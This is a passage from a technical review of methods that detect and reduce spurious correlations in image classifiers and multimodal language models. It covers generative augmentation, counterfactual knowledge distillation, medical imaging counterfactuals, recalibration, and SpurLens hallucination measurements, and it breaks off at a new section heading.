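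That advantage is smaller on the PASCAL dataset, where Liang and colleagues tested ten pairs. Adding 8,000 generated images raised exclusive mAP from 57.56 to 64.26 but lowered cooccur mAP from 86.65 to 85.08. The weighted loss achieved most of the same gain, with an exclusive mAP of 63.00, and a smaller drop in cooccur mAP, to 86.23.

### A better classifier with the same bias score

DecoupleGen improved the bias score for only three of the 14 classes that had enough test photographs and a high enough score to compare, while feature splitting improved it for eight. But across the same classes, DecoupleGen raised exclusive mAP by an average of 3.68 points and cooccur mAP by 2.24, while feature splitting lowered them by 0.29 and 0.71.

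The bias score is a ratio, so it stays the same if the classifier's confidence rises by the same proportion with and without the companion. Like the recall gap, it can also shrink because the classifier does worse when the companion is present. For the microwave, whose companion here is a cabinet, DecoupleGen slightly worsened the bias score, from 1.49 to 1.60, even though it raised exclusive AP from 31.0 to 37.7 and cooccur AP from 59.2 to 68.4.

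DecoupleGen's classifier is the better choice for finding microwaves outside kitchens. But the results give less support to the idea that it separates objects from the things they usually appear with. Accuracy also rose on the 60 objects that the method didn't target, so part of the benefit is probably better recognition in general.

Feature splitting does slightly worse on these 14 classes, which also suggests that its gain on all 20 comes largely from classes with few exclusive test photographs, such as skis.

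### New companions

The generated images broke up many of the old pairs but created new ones. Wine glasses now often appeared with dining tables, and cups with spoons. Liang and colleagues identify a different cause for each. The table was already in the original photograph, and the background word preserved it after the person was gone. The generator added the spoon, which was in neither the photograph nor the prompt.

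Generated images often contain unrequested objects. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this object hallucination and attributes it to the model's assumptions about what completes a scene. The problem also affects scenes generated for testing. Gairola and colleagues used only 44.6% of theirs after checking for missing and unrequested objects and balancing the groups.

DecoupleGen's filter checks for an object's usual companion, so it misses new companions introduced in the generated images. Liang and colleagues suggest tracking which objects appear together during generation and making further images to compensate. They also measured the bias score for each object's second-strongest companion, which the method hadn't targeted. The score improved for nine of 13 objects and stayed about the same for the others, so the new pairs didn't noticeably worsen this bias. That check doesn't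 cover companions that became common only in the generated images.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) replaces the background instead, on the grounds that editing only the object can leave other spurious cues in place. This would remove the dining table, but also the resemblance to the original scene that DecoupleGen is designed to keep.

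### Cost and failures

DecoupleGen tunes the generator separately on every photograph, with 300 steps in each of the two phases, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge is slow for large collections. It also fails on very small objects, because something like a remote control may cover too few pixels for the generator to learn a word for it. In crowded scenes, the new picture may lose things that should have stayed, such as a cake on a table.

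The method needs object masks and a list of pairs to separate. *SAGE* (2026) avoids the list by clustering the photographs within each class and generating more images for the small clusters. It reaches 89.5% accuracy on the worst-classified group of the Waterbirds photographs. But a cluster may not correspond to any one object, so this approach doesn't identify which accompanying object caused the problem.

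### Animals and objects in six settings

Liang and colleagues also used NICO, which has 60 classes of animals and objects in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Each combination of class and context is a group. The largest group has 811 training photographs, and some have none. Here DecoupleGen learns a word for the object instead of the background, then uses it to generate the object in new contexts. It adds 229,000 images without filtering them, bringing every group to 811.

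Accuracy on the worst group rose from 35.0% to 49.2%, and overall accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Generating the same number of images from prompts alone gave 33.5% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training.

The 49.2% only equals an earlier result by Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*. Their method steers the generator towards images that an existing classifier finds uncertain. At each step, it changes the image x in the direction

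∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(y | x) + ω ∇ H(f(x))

The first term makes the image look like a natural picture, and the second makes it match the label y. H is the entropy of the classifier's prediction f(x), which is highest when the prediction is most uncertain. The weights γ and ω set the strength of the last two terms. On COCO-Stuff, this method reached an exclusive mAP of 25.55 with 18,000 images, which is lower than DecoupleGen's.

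Worst-group accuracy is an unstable measure. NICO's 17,483 test photographs cover 360 groups, or about 49 each, so a single photograph changes the accuracy of an average-sized group by about two percentage points. When Liang and colleagues left out the smallest groups and compared accuracies across the rest, the generation methods performed similarly, and all improved on ordinary training.

### Realism against statistical balance

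The NICO results suggest that performance depends on more than statistical balance. Different sets with 811 images per group gave results ranging from 33.5% to 49.2%, although the small groups make that range uncertain. On COCO-Stuff, inpainting and DecoupleGen added equal numbers of images without the companion. DecoupleGen gained 3.1 points, while inpainting gained 1.2 with an error bar almost as large. DecoupleGen's advantage may come from variety as well as realism, because it also redraws the object in new positions and sometimes beside different objects.

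The filter's effect is evidence that balance contributes to the gain. Without the filter, the gain falls from 3.1 points to 1.6, even though filtered and unfiltered images come from the same generator and look equally realistic. A realistic image that still contains the companion object does little to weaken the spurious pattern.

Exact balance seems less important. COCO has approximately 297 rackets beside people and 3 without per 10,000 images. Adding 297 generated rackets without people would make a racket about equally likely in images with people (5.5%) and without (6.1%). If the larger set added images in the same proportions, the likelihood without people would rise to about 26%, and a person would become evidence against a racket. This should lower the cooccur score, but on COCO-Stuff the score rose. The network probably learned more about the objects themselves from the extra images,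 which outweighed the skewed proportions. That may not have happened on PASCAL, where the cooccur score fell.

Realism can mean that the object looks real or that the scene is plausible. Liu, Bader and Kim (2025), in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, edited photographs of pets, aircraft and cars to give them either plausible or impossible backgrounds, such as a Yorkshire terrier on an oil rig. The edits kept the original object's pixels, so the object itself still looked real. CLIP averaged 92.0% accuracy after tuning on images with plausible backgrounds and 91.4% with impossible ones, compared with 90.8% for the unedited photographs. Most of the difference came from aircraft.

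Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that a standard realism score, FID, did not predict how useful generated images were for training a classifier. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones in a network's feature space, and lower is better. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, the images with the best FID (10.84) produced a classifier with 57.7% accuracy, while those with the worst (21.36) produced one with 65.7%. They still concluded that generated images have to stay close to the real data, because a prompt alone can produce a drawing of a toucan or the wrong kind of "sorrel", which can mean a horse or a plant.

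These results fit the earlier finding that grey boxes worked as well as inpainting for SPIRE. A floating wine glass is physically impossible, but the network can still learn from it what a wine glass looks like. Gairola and colleagues also pasted in objects that rarely appear together, without trying to make the scene believable. On real COCO photographs, this narrowed the performance gap between objects in usual and unusual combinations by up to 1.6 points.

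DecoupleGen omits one of SPIRE's precautions. Every image it adds contains a target object without its companion, so a network could learn to treat traces of the generator as a sign of those objects. Because 20 classes share the same generator, the traces are weak evidence for any one of them, and the gains on real photographs show that the network also learned something else. The risk is greater when repairing a single class, and a developer could then add generated images that lack the target object.

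## Counterfactual images for cues without object masks: the medical cases

SPIRE and DecoupleGen both start from a companion object that someone has already identified. Medical images often contain cues that nobody has identified and that can't be outlined, such as the size of a cell. The stickers beside skin lesions were easier to find because a program could search for their distinctive colours. When the cue is unknown, a generator can alter an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a person can then look at what changed in the image.

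### Changing an image until the answer changes

Laboratories count follicles in slices of rat ovary to test whether chemicals harm fertility. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) wanted to automate this counting in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. A follicle is an egg cell with its surrounding cells. It is "primordial" if it has a single ring of granulosa cells and "growing" if it has more. A network trained on 1,600 follicles was very accurate on test images. Its heatmaps suggested that it wasn't using the number of rings, but they didn't show what it was using instead.

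The researchers then trained a classifier on cropped follicles and used a generator to turn each type into the other. To make the classifier predict "growing", the generator enlarged the follicle instead of adding a ring. The classifier was relying on size, which a heatmap cannot highlight because it is not a region of the image.

Such an altered image is a visual counterfactual explanation. SPIRE's user chooses an edit and checks whether the answer changes, whereas this search starts with the new answer and finds an edit that produces it.

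Changing an image's pixels along the classifier's gradient usually changes the prediction by adding noise too faint to see. Bender and colleagues therefore used a generative model g, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image. They adjusted z in small steps to raise f_c′(g(z)), the classifier's probability for the other class c′. They continued until this probability reached 0.8, because images at the decision boundary change a classifier little when added to its training data.

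### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses these images to repair the classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the following procedure:

1. Train a classifier, the "student", on the available data.
2. For each image x with label y, generate an altered image x̃ that the student puts in another class.
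3. Ask a teacher whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add x̃ to the training data with the original label y.
5. Retrain the student, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the generator enlarges a primordial follicle without adding a ring. The teacher rejects the change of class, and the image is added to the training set as a large primordial follicle, a rare combination in the real data. If the generator had also added a ring, the new class would be correct. The 2023 version added such images with their new label. The 2025 algorithm discards them, although the paper's text still describes adding them.

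Ordinary validation accuracy is unreliable for deciding when to stop, because the validation images contain the same cue. Bender and colleagues instead use "feedback accuracy", the share of generated changes on validation images that the teacher accepts.

### Five datasets

The 2025 study tested CFKD on these tasks:

- **Square:** judge the brightness of a small square when the background's brightness usually matches it.
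- **Smiling:** recognise a smile when the opacity of a copyright tag goes with smiling, much like the planted hospital tags in the X-ray tests.
- **Blond hair:** recognise blond hair when few of the blond people are men.
- **Camelyon17:** detect cancer in tissue images when the hospital predicts the diagnosis.
- **Follicles:** tell growing from primordial follicles.

The follicle set contains 776 small primordial, 459 large growing, 155 large primordial and 117 small growing follicles. A classifier that used only size would be right 82% of the time. The researchers therefore report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on these four groups, on which the same classifier would score 50%.

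The first four tasks each used 1,000 images, with a correlation of 0.96 between cue and class. If both classes and both versions of the cue are equally common, the cue indicates the wrong class in about 20 images per task.

| Task | Original classifier | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | DFR | GroupDRO | DiffAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
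| Smiling | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 63.1 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 65.9 |

DiffAug adds random edits from a diffusion model. GroupDRO trains the network to do better on the group it classifies worst, and DFR reweights the groups and retrains the last layer. P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from the network's features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD came first on four tasks, though its lead on blond hair was only 1.6 points. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary over repeated runs.

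As the correlation grew stronger, CFKD's accuracy barely changed on Square and stayed fairly stable on Smiling, while DFR, RR-ClArC and the original classifier got much worse. CFKD also worked with a perfect correlation, when the data contain no counterexamples and neither DFR nor RR-ClArC can run.

CFKD also depends on the quality of the generator. The results above use the generator SCE. With three other generators, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 48.4% to 55.3%, no better than the unrepaired model's.

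### Who the teacher was

Most of these tests used an "oracle" teacher, a second network trained on a larger dataset without the planted correlation. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for CFKD than it looks, because CFKD received judgements from a network that had learned from unbiased data. Bender and colleagues write that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. The oracle also explains how CFKD could work without counterexamples, since the teacher supplied the missing information. The 2023 paper acknowledges that an oracle is unrealistic, because anyone with the unbiased data should train on them.

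Delzer and Bender, who both worked on CFKD, write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) that the group labels are unrealistic too. They instead derive groups by clustering heatmaps, which may not work for a cue such as follicle size.

On Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, the researchers also tried a human teacher and a teacher that used masks. The mask teacher checks whether an edit falls mainly on the true feature, using the sign of ⟨|x − x̃|, M⟩, where M is 1 on that feature and −1 elsewhere. The follicle set includes masks of the true and spurious features for such tests. Both teachers improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit comes from the teacher's judgements and not from the extra images alone.

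Under the 2025 algorithm, if the teacher wrongly accepts an enlarged follicle, CFKD loses only a useful image, but if the teacher overlooks an added ring, a growing follicle enters the training set labelled "primordial". The 2023 paper argues that CFKD tolerates the teacher's errors as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. That may hold for scattered mistakes, but a teacher who also judged follicles by size would approve the changes that CFKD is supposed to catch.

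### Faster generators

SCE takes about 50 seconds per image, or about 14 hours for 1,000 images, because it repeatedly computes gradients through a diffusion model. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduces DiDAE, which replaces this search with a single calculation. DiDAE uses a pre-trained network such as CLIP to turn the photograph into a list of numbers z. It then changes z along one direction v from a "dictionary" of directions, each ideally standing for one visible property, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result.

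To choose the size of the change, they first approximate the classifier by a linear score w·z and then compute

z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·v) v

The new score w·z′ is −w·z, so the approximate classifier gives the opposite answer. The move can be so large that the result is unlike anything in the diffusion model's training data. The October 2026 version of *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the image's value along v to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set. It also replaces a lossy encoding of the original image with one that can reproduce the image exactly.

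The table compares both versions with SCE. Gain is the share of the remaining error that CFKD removes. For example, raising average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% removes 43.4 of the 48.9 percentage points of error, a gain of 88.8%.

| Version and task | SCE, images per second | DiDAE, images per second | SCE, gain | DiDAE, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, Square | 0.02 | 64.2 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
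| January, blond hair | 0.02 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| October, Square | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 77.0 ± 2.2 |
| October, blond hair | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 35.5 ± 2.3 |
| October, Camelyon17 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

DiDAE is only about 17 times as fast as SCE on the medical images, compared with over 2,000 times on Square. Its higher gain on the medical images is uncertain because it varied widely over four runs and SCE had only one run. The improvement is clearer on blond hair, but the dictionary for that test came from labelled face attributes, so the test doesn't represent a cue nobody has annotated. The Camelyon17 dictionary needed no such labels.

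DiDAE can also reduce the teacher's work. All the images made with one direction should show the same kind of change, so the teacher can judge each direction once instead of judging every image. With five directions, three classifiers and 100 images per direction for each classifier, five judgements would replace 1,500. In single runs, judging by direction did not reduce the gain on Square (80.1 against 79.2), but it lowered the gain on blond hair from 32.7 to 20.9. When a direction mixes hair colour with another attribute, the teacher can wrongly accept or reject a whole batch with one judgement.

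The October version can search for unknown cues by ranking directions by how often they change the real classifier's output. It counts a change only if re-encoding the finished image confirms that the intended property changed. In a test with fireboats, the planted cue, a jet of water, ranked first with 92 confirmed changes. Another direction had 309 predicted changes but only four confirmed ones.

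For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, the ranking found graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, and railway tracks, which were new. Correcting the classifier's reliance on tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence because the test had only 28 freight cars with tracks, and classifying one more of them correctly would add 0.9 points to the average.

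### Switching the view of a chest X-ray

The direction of a chest X-ray affects the whole image, so there is no object to mask. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator called RadCF to switch X-rays between front-to-back and back-to-front views. RadCF encodes an image together with its recorded view and the patient's age, sex and disease status, then regenerates the image from the same code with only the recorded view changed.

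The researchers trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), using the X-ray view as a planted shortcut at ten different strengths. At the strongest, 81% of the back-to-front training images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. As the shortcut grew stronger, the share of answers that changed when RadCF switched the view rose from 11% to 47%. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, which would not have revealed the shortcut.

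As a control, they flipped, slightly shifted or recoloured the original X-rays. These edits changed a roughly constant share of answers at every shortcut strength, so the classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any alteration. The control doesn't test whether the classifiers react to traces left by RadCF, but a constant reaction to those traces wouldn't explain why RadCF's edits changed more answers as the shortcut got stronger. Some changed answers may still be reasonable, because RadCF may also change whether an image shows an effusion. In a separate test where RadCF switched the view, other classifiers, themselves imperfect, found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the altered images.

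Xing and colleagues then added view-switched images to the training data, keeping each image's disease label. The table gives the results for the strongest shortcut. Every augmented set was the same size.

| Training | AUROC, real images | AUROC, switched images | Answers changed by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.703 ± 0.036 | 0.531 ± 0.039 | 59.3% |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.734 ± 0.024 | 0.581 ± 0.024 | 46.8% |
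| Crops, rotations and colour changes | 0.714 ± 0.021 | 0.528 ± 0.034 | 65.5% |
| View-switched images | 0.712 ± 0.042 | 0.683 ± 0.027 | 11.5% |

A classifier could do well on this test by learning the artifacts of one generator. To prevent this, according to the appendix, one version of RadCF generates the training images and a separately adapted version generates the test images, but the main text names the same version for both. Two versions of one design may also leave similar artifacts, so the test is only partly independent.

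The view-switched images made the classifier much less sensitive to generated changes of view, but they didn't measurably improve AUROC on real X-rays. The difference in AUROC between the two real views fell only from 0.084 to 0.071, while duplicating rare combinations reduced it to 0.030. The method doesn't need masks, but it needs the view recorded for every training image, so it can only repair cues that are already known.

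### Removing the lesion from a mammogram

*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) removes the lesion, the feature that defines the class, from mammograms. A diffusion model trained on healthy mammograms fills the boxes that radiologists drew around lesions. This changes the correct label to "healthy", just as hiding the racket in a photograph changes its label to "no racket". The aim is to miss fewer cancers by training on pairs of images that differ mainly in the lesion.

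They added 1,410 of these images to a training set of 16,000 and tested four classifiers on 4,000 real mammograms. Specificity is the percentage of healthy images that a classifier correctly labels as healthy.

| Classifier | Recall | Specificity | AUROC | Recall at 80% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 63.5 → 68.1 | 82.6 → 78.2 | 80.3 → 80.2 | 65.9 → 66.5 |
| ViT | 63.1 → 63.7 | 81.6 → 81.7 | 77.8 → 78.4 | 63.7 → 65.0 |
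| Mammo-CLIP | 69.0 → 70.7 | 85.2 → 83.8 | 84.6 → 84.8 | 73.7 → 74.7 |
| FPN-MIL | 73.1 → 75.0 | 80.2 → 78.6 | 84.1 → 84.0 | 73.2 → 74.5 |

The edited images helped a little at most. ConvNeXt found more abnormal images but also raised more false alarms, much as it would have with a lower threshold. At a fixed specificity of 80%, recall rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points. All four changes were in the same direction, but each recall figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points because the test set has only roughly 1,300 abnormal images.

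Every edited mammogram is labelled healthy, so a classifier could learn to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of health. SPIRE avoids this by balancing its edits across the labels. A radiologist who didn't know which images were edited rated 70 edited images slightly less realistic than 30 real ones. In a second study with six radiologists, larger repairs tended to get lower ratings. Garcia and colleagues didn't test whether the classifiers relied less on any spurious cue, so the results concern detection only.

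### Recalibrating instead of editing

If the cue is known and recorded for every patient, editing images may be unnecessary. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) studied classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then gives patients with drains higher scores, partly because the disease was more common among them in the training data.

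The correction removes that difference in starting probability. If a fraction π_g of group g had the disease in training, a score r becomes

r′ = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g))(1 − r)]

where π* is a reference rate shared by both groups. As an invented example, let the rates be 75% with a drain and 25% without, and let π* be 50%. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.50, while 0.40 for a patient without one becomes 0.67. The second patient now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that disease is equally common in both.

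They tested a DenseNet on "aligned" cases, where relying on the drain gives the right answer, and "misaligned" cases, where it gives the wrong one. Recalibration raised AUROC on the misaligned cases from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered it on the aligned ones from nearly 1.00 to 0.73. Recalibration also beat DFR. With MedSigLIP, a large pre-trained medical network, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on misaligned cases and fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned ones, which suggests that the correction went too far. These figures come from only 100 test images.

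The correction keeps the order of patients within each group and changes only how the groups rank against each other, so it can't make the network better at recognising a collapsed lung. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the patients. In a hospital where most people with a collapsed lung already have a drain, it could make the overall ranking worse, but the patients without drains are the ones whose collapsed lung may not have been found yet.

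Recalibration takes much less work than CFKD or view-switching, but it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. CFKD and view-switching don't need this information after training. No study has compared the three on the same data.

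## SpurLens: missed and imagined objects in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. People can ask it about almost any object, so a search limited to COCO's 80 outlined categories covers little of what it does. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to suggest the cues. In one example, Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

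### How the search works

SpurLens needs an object, a large collection of photographs and a model to test:

1. GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object. Further questions to GPT-4 weed out parts of the object and things with no clear outline, such as sunlight.
2. OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector (a program that searches for any object named in words), looks for each cue in each photograph. The photograph's score is the detector's highest confidence in any match, or 0 if it finds none.
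3. The tested model answers three versions of "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. SpurLens selects the cue with the largest difference between these two groups.

Nobody has to inspect neurons, as people did for Salient ImageNet. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also automates the search, and doesn't require a classification task.

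SpurLens runs the test separately on photographs with and without the object. Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and the hallucination rate (HR) is the share when it is absent. With s for images that have the cue and c for images free of it, the two gaps are

PA gap = PA_s − PA_c

HR gap = HR_s − HR_c

The four groups of images match SPIRE's splits. PA_s is accuracy on Both and PA_c is accuracy on Just Main, so the PA gap is the recall gap. When the object is absent, "no" is the right answer, so accuracy is 1 − HR_s on Just Spurious and 1 − HR_c on Neither. Accuracy on Neither minus accuracy on Just Spurious is therefore HR_s − HR_c, the hallucination gap. Unlike SPIRE, SpurLens uses only the two ends of each ranking, where the cue is most clearly present or absent.

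### Five models

The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, averaged over classes. Qwen3.5-9B dates from February 2026 and the other models from 2024. The ImageNet columns cover 100 classes.

| Model | Object present, COCO: cue / no cue | Object absent, COCO: cue / no cue | Object absent, ImageNet: cue / no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 / 80.1 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 12.1 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 / 86.4 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
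| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 / 80.0 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 9.0 / 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6 / 79.6 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 / 67.6 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 5.2 / 0.2 |

GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop in recognition, from 88.0% to 67.6%. On ImageNet, its hallucination rate rose from 0.2% without the cue to 5.2% with it, which is still low but 26 times as high. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.2% is rounded and could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. On COCO, the rate rose eightfold.

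Some of the imagined objects may be real but unlabelled. Hosseini and colleagues left keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of the COCO hallucination test for this reason, and ImageNet's labels are much less complete than COCO's. A cleaner test used Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs show a cue without its object. GPT-4o-mini reported the object in 3.2% of them, compared with 0.3% of random ImageNet pictures.

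The errors also occur outside yes-or-no questions. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO photographs in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

The court was the strongest cue for tennis rackets in all five models, with gaps of 12.0 to 19.3 points. SPIRE couldn't test this cue on COCO.

### How much of the gap is chance?

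To check the detector, people looked at the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for each of 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes. They agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 92.5% of the COCO images and 89.4% of the ImageNet images. Hosseini and colleagues also recomputed the recognition gap from human labels for 20 pairs of object and cue. These gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the original ones, so detector errors probably don't explain the results.

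Chance matters more, because SpurLens tries many cues and reports the largest gap, which will be above zero even if none of the cues has any effect. The researchers estimated the gap expected by chance by ranking the photographs at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On COCO, this chance gap averaged 10.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, about half of its reported gap of 20.4. The other three 2024 models had chance gaps of 8.4 to 8.7 points, compared with reported gaps of about 15 or 16. The paper gives no chance gap for Qwen3.5-9B, so it is hard to tell how much of its 10.5-point gap is real. Choosing the cue on half the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

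### Dropping the object from the picture

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the object and left the cue. The models they tested cut a picture into small patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers. The researchers used COCO's object masks to find the patches that overlapped the object, and dropped those patches' tokens before they entered the vision encoder, which processes the image. Jain and colleagues had dropped tokens in the same way with vision transformers to avoid blacking out parts of the image.

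| Model | "Yes" with cue | "Yes" without cue | "Yes" on a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 35.3% | 15.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 34.8% | 15.1% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

With the object's tokens removed, all three models wrongly reported the object much more often than they did for ordinary photographs without it. One likely reason is that the rest of the picture still fits the object, including any shadow it cast. Removing tokens also makes the input unfamiliar, which could itself cause errors. Even so, the models answered "yes" more than twice as often when the cue was present.

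Two models sometimes reported objects in a completely black image. Because the image contains no cues, these answers must come from the wording of the question or a general tendency to say "yes".

### Warning the model

Because these models follow written instructions, the researchers tested whether warning them about the cue would be enough, using five changes to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers Qwen2-VL gave on 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues (object present) and on Spurious ImageNet and random pictures (object absent).

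| Prompt | Object present: cue / no cue | Object absent: cue / no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 98.1 / 91.9 | 9.5 / 1.2 |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 98.5 / 92.4 | 8.6 / 1.0 |
| Attend to details, beware of the background | 97.5 / 89.3 | 16.4 / 0.8 |
| Describe the image first | 95.2 / 82.3 | 4.0 / 0.4 |
| Warning with a list of possible cues | 96.5 / 85.9 | 5.5 / 0.5 |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 97.0 / 88.9 | 4.8 / 0.8 |

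Naming the strongest cue in the prompt halved the false reports, but the model also missed more objects that appeared without the cue. Asking the model to describe the image first had a similar effect. These prompts mostly made the model more reluctant to say "yes". Only the majority vote improved all four figures, and the gains were small.

Part of the problem lies in the vision encoder, which prompting doesn't change. Simple classifiers trained on Qwen2-VL's image features had an average recognition gap of 8.2 points on the same 15 classes, but their gaps on individual classes correlated only weakly with the full model's (0.25).

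Retraining helps more. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds cues with a language model and a detector, as SpurLens does, then trains on two of the four splits. In its simplest form, the loss is

L = −E[log P(yes)] over Just Main + λ E[log P(yes)] over Just Spurious

The first term encourages "yes" when the object appears without the cue, and the second discourages "yes" when the cue appears without the object. A model could satisfy both terms by treating the cue as evidence against the object, a risk that SPIRE avoids by balancing its splits. The results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. In August 2026, with a more cautious version of the loss, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the worst of the four splits rose from 47.5% to 59.2%. Those splits include Both, where the object and cue appear together and this problem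 would lower accuracy. The test images came from the same procedure as the training images, so the gain may be smaller on other images.

### Different photographs or the same one

Like the racket's recall gap, these gaps may partly reflect other differences between the photographs. In the class-by-class results, the strongest cue for hydrants is a storm drain. Photographs with a visible storm drain may tend to be taken closer to the kerb, which would also make the hydrant look larger. A model that did not use storm drains would still find those hydrants more easily. Camera distance would then be a confounder, a common cause of both the cue's visibility and the right answer. The same could be true of wrist rests, the strongest cue for keyboards in most of the models, since they show up best in close-ups of a desk.

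Erasing the storm drain from a single photograph is stronger evidence of cause, because the hydrant's size and lighting stay the same, although the edit may leave traces. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, edited COCO photographs for this reason. They replaced one object with an unlikely one, then asked about another object that was still there. The effect is the fall in accuracy on that second object:

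CAC = accuracy on original images − accuracy on edited images

Across nine models, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points, including 3.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The August 2026 retraining study reports a 5.1-point drop for the original Qwen3.5-9B, about half that model's SpurLens gap. Confounding could explain some of the difference, but so could the choice of cues, because SpurLens picks the cue with the largest gap and Xu and colleagues didn't. Their edit also adds an object, which may distract the model, and they acknowledge that the edit can damage the object in the question.

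*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for such damage by running the photograph through the same editing program with an instruction to preserve everything. If the answer changes after this edit too, the missing object may not have caused the original change.

### Newer models

The 2026 version of SpurLens also tests GPT-5 on the 15 ImageNet classes. GPT-5's recognition gap was 22.7 points for a gymnast's horizontal bar, with a foam pit as the cue, and 2.0 points for a seat belt, with a headrest as the cue. These gaps are the largest of many, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

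*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test that erases one of two objects that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, then asks about the erased object. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these questions from 43.2% to 47.4%, but lowered the larger Qwen3.5-27B's from 48.0% to 46.4%. Many of the questions are deliberately misleading, such as asking what material the missing wheels are made of, so the scores reflect both reliance on context and a tendency to accept a false premise.

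In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models in July 2026. They erased an expected part of an object, such as a drain hole, from 118 photographs and asked the models whether that part was visible.

| Model | Correct, original photograph | Correct, part erased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% |

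Claude's low score comes mostly from answering "visible but hard to see", which counts as wrong. It called the missing part "clearly visible" in only 16.1% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models in the main comparison. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason didn't help. A missing part is a harder test than a missing companion, because a sink nearly always has a drain, while a hydrant can easily appear without its usual companion. There seem to be no published tests of either kind for models released in late 2026.

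### Removing an object from a driving model's view

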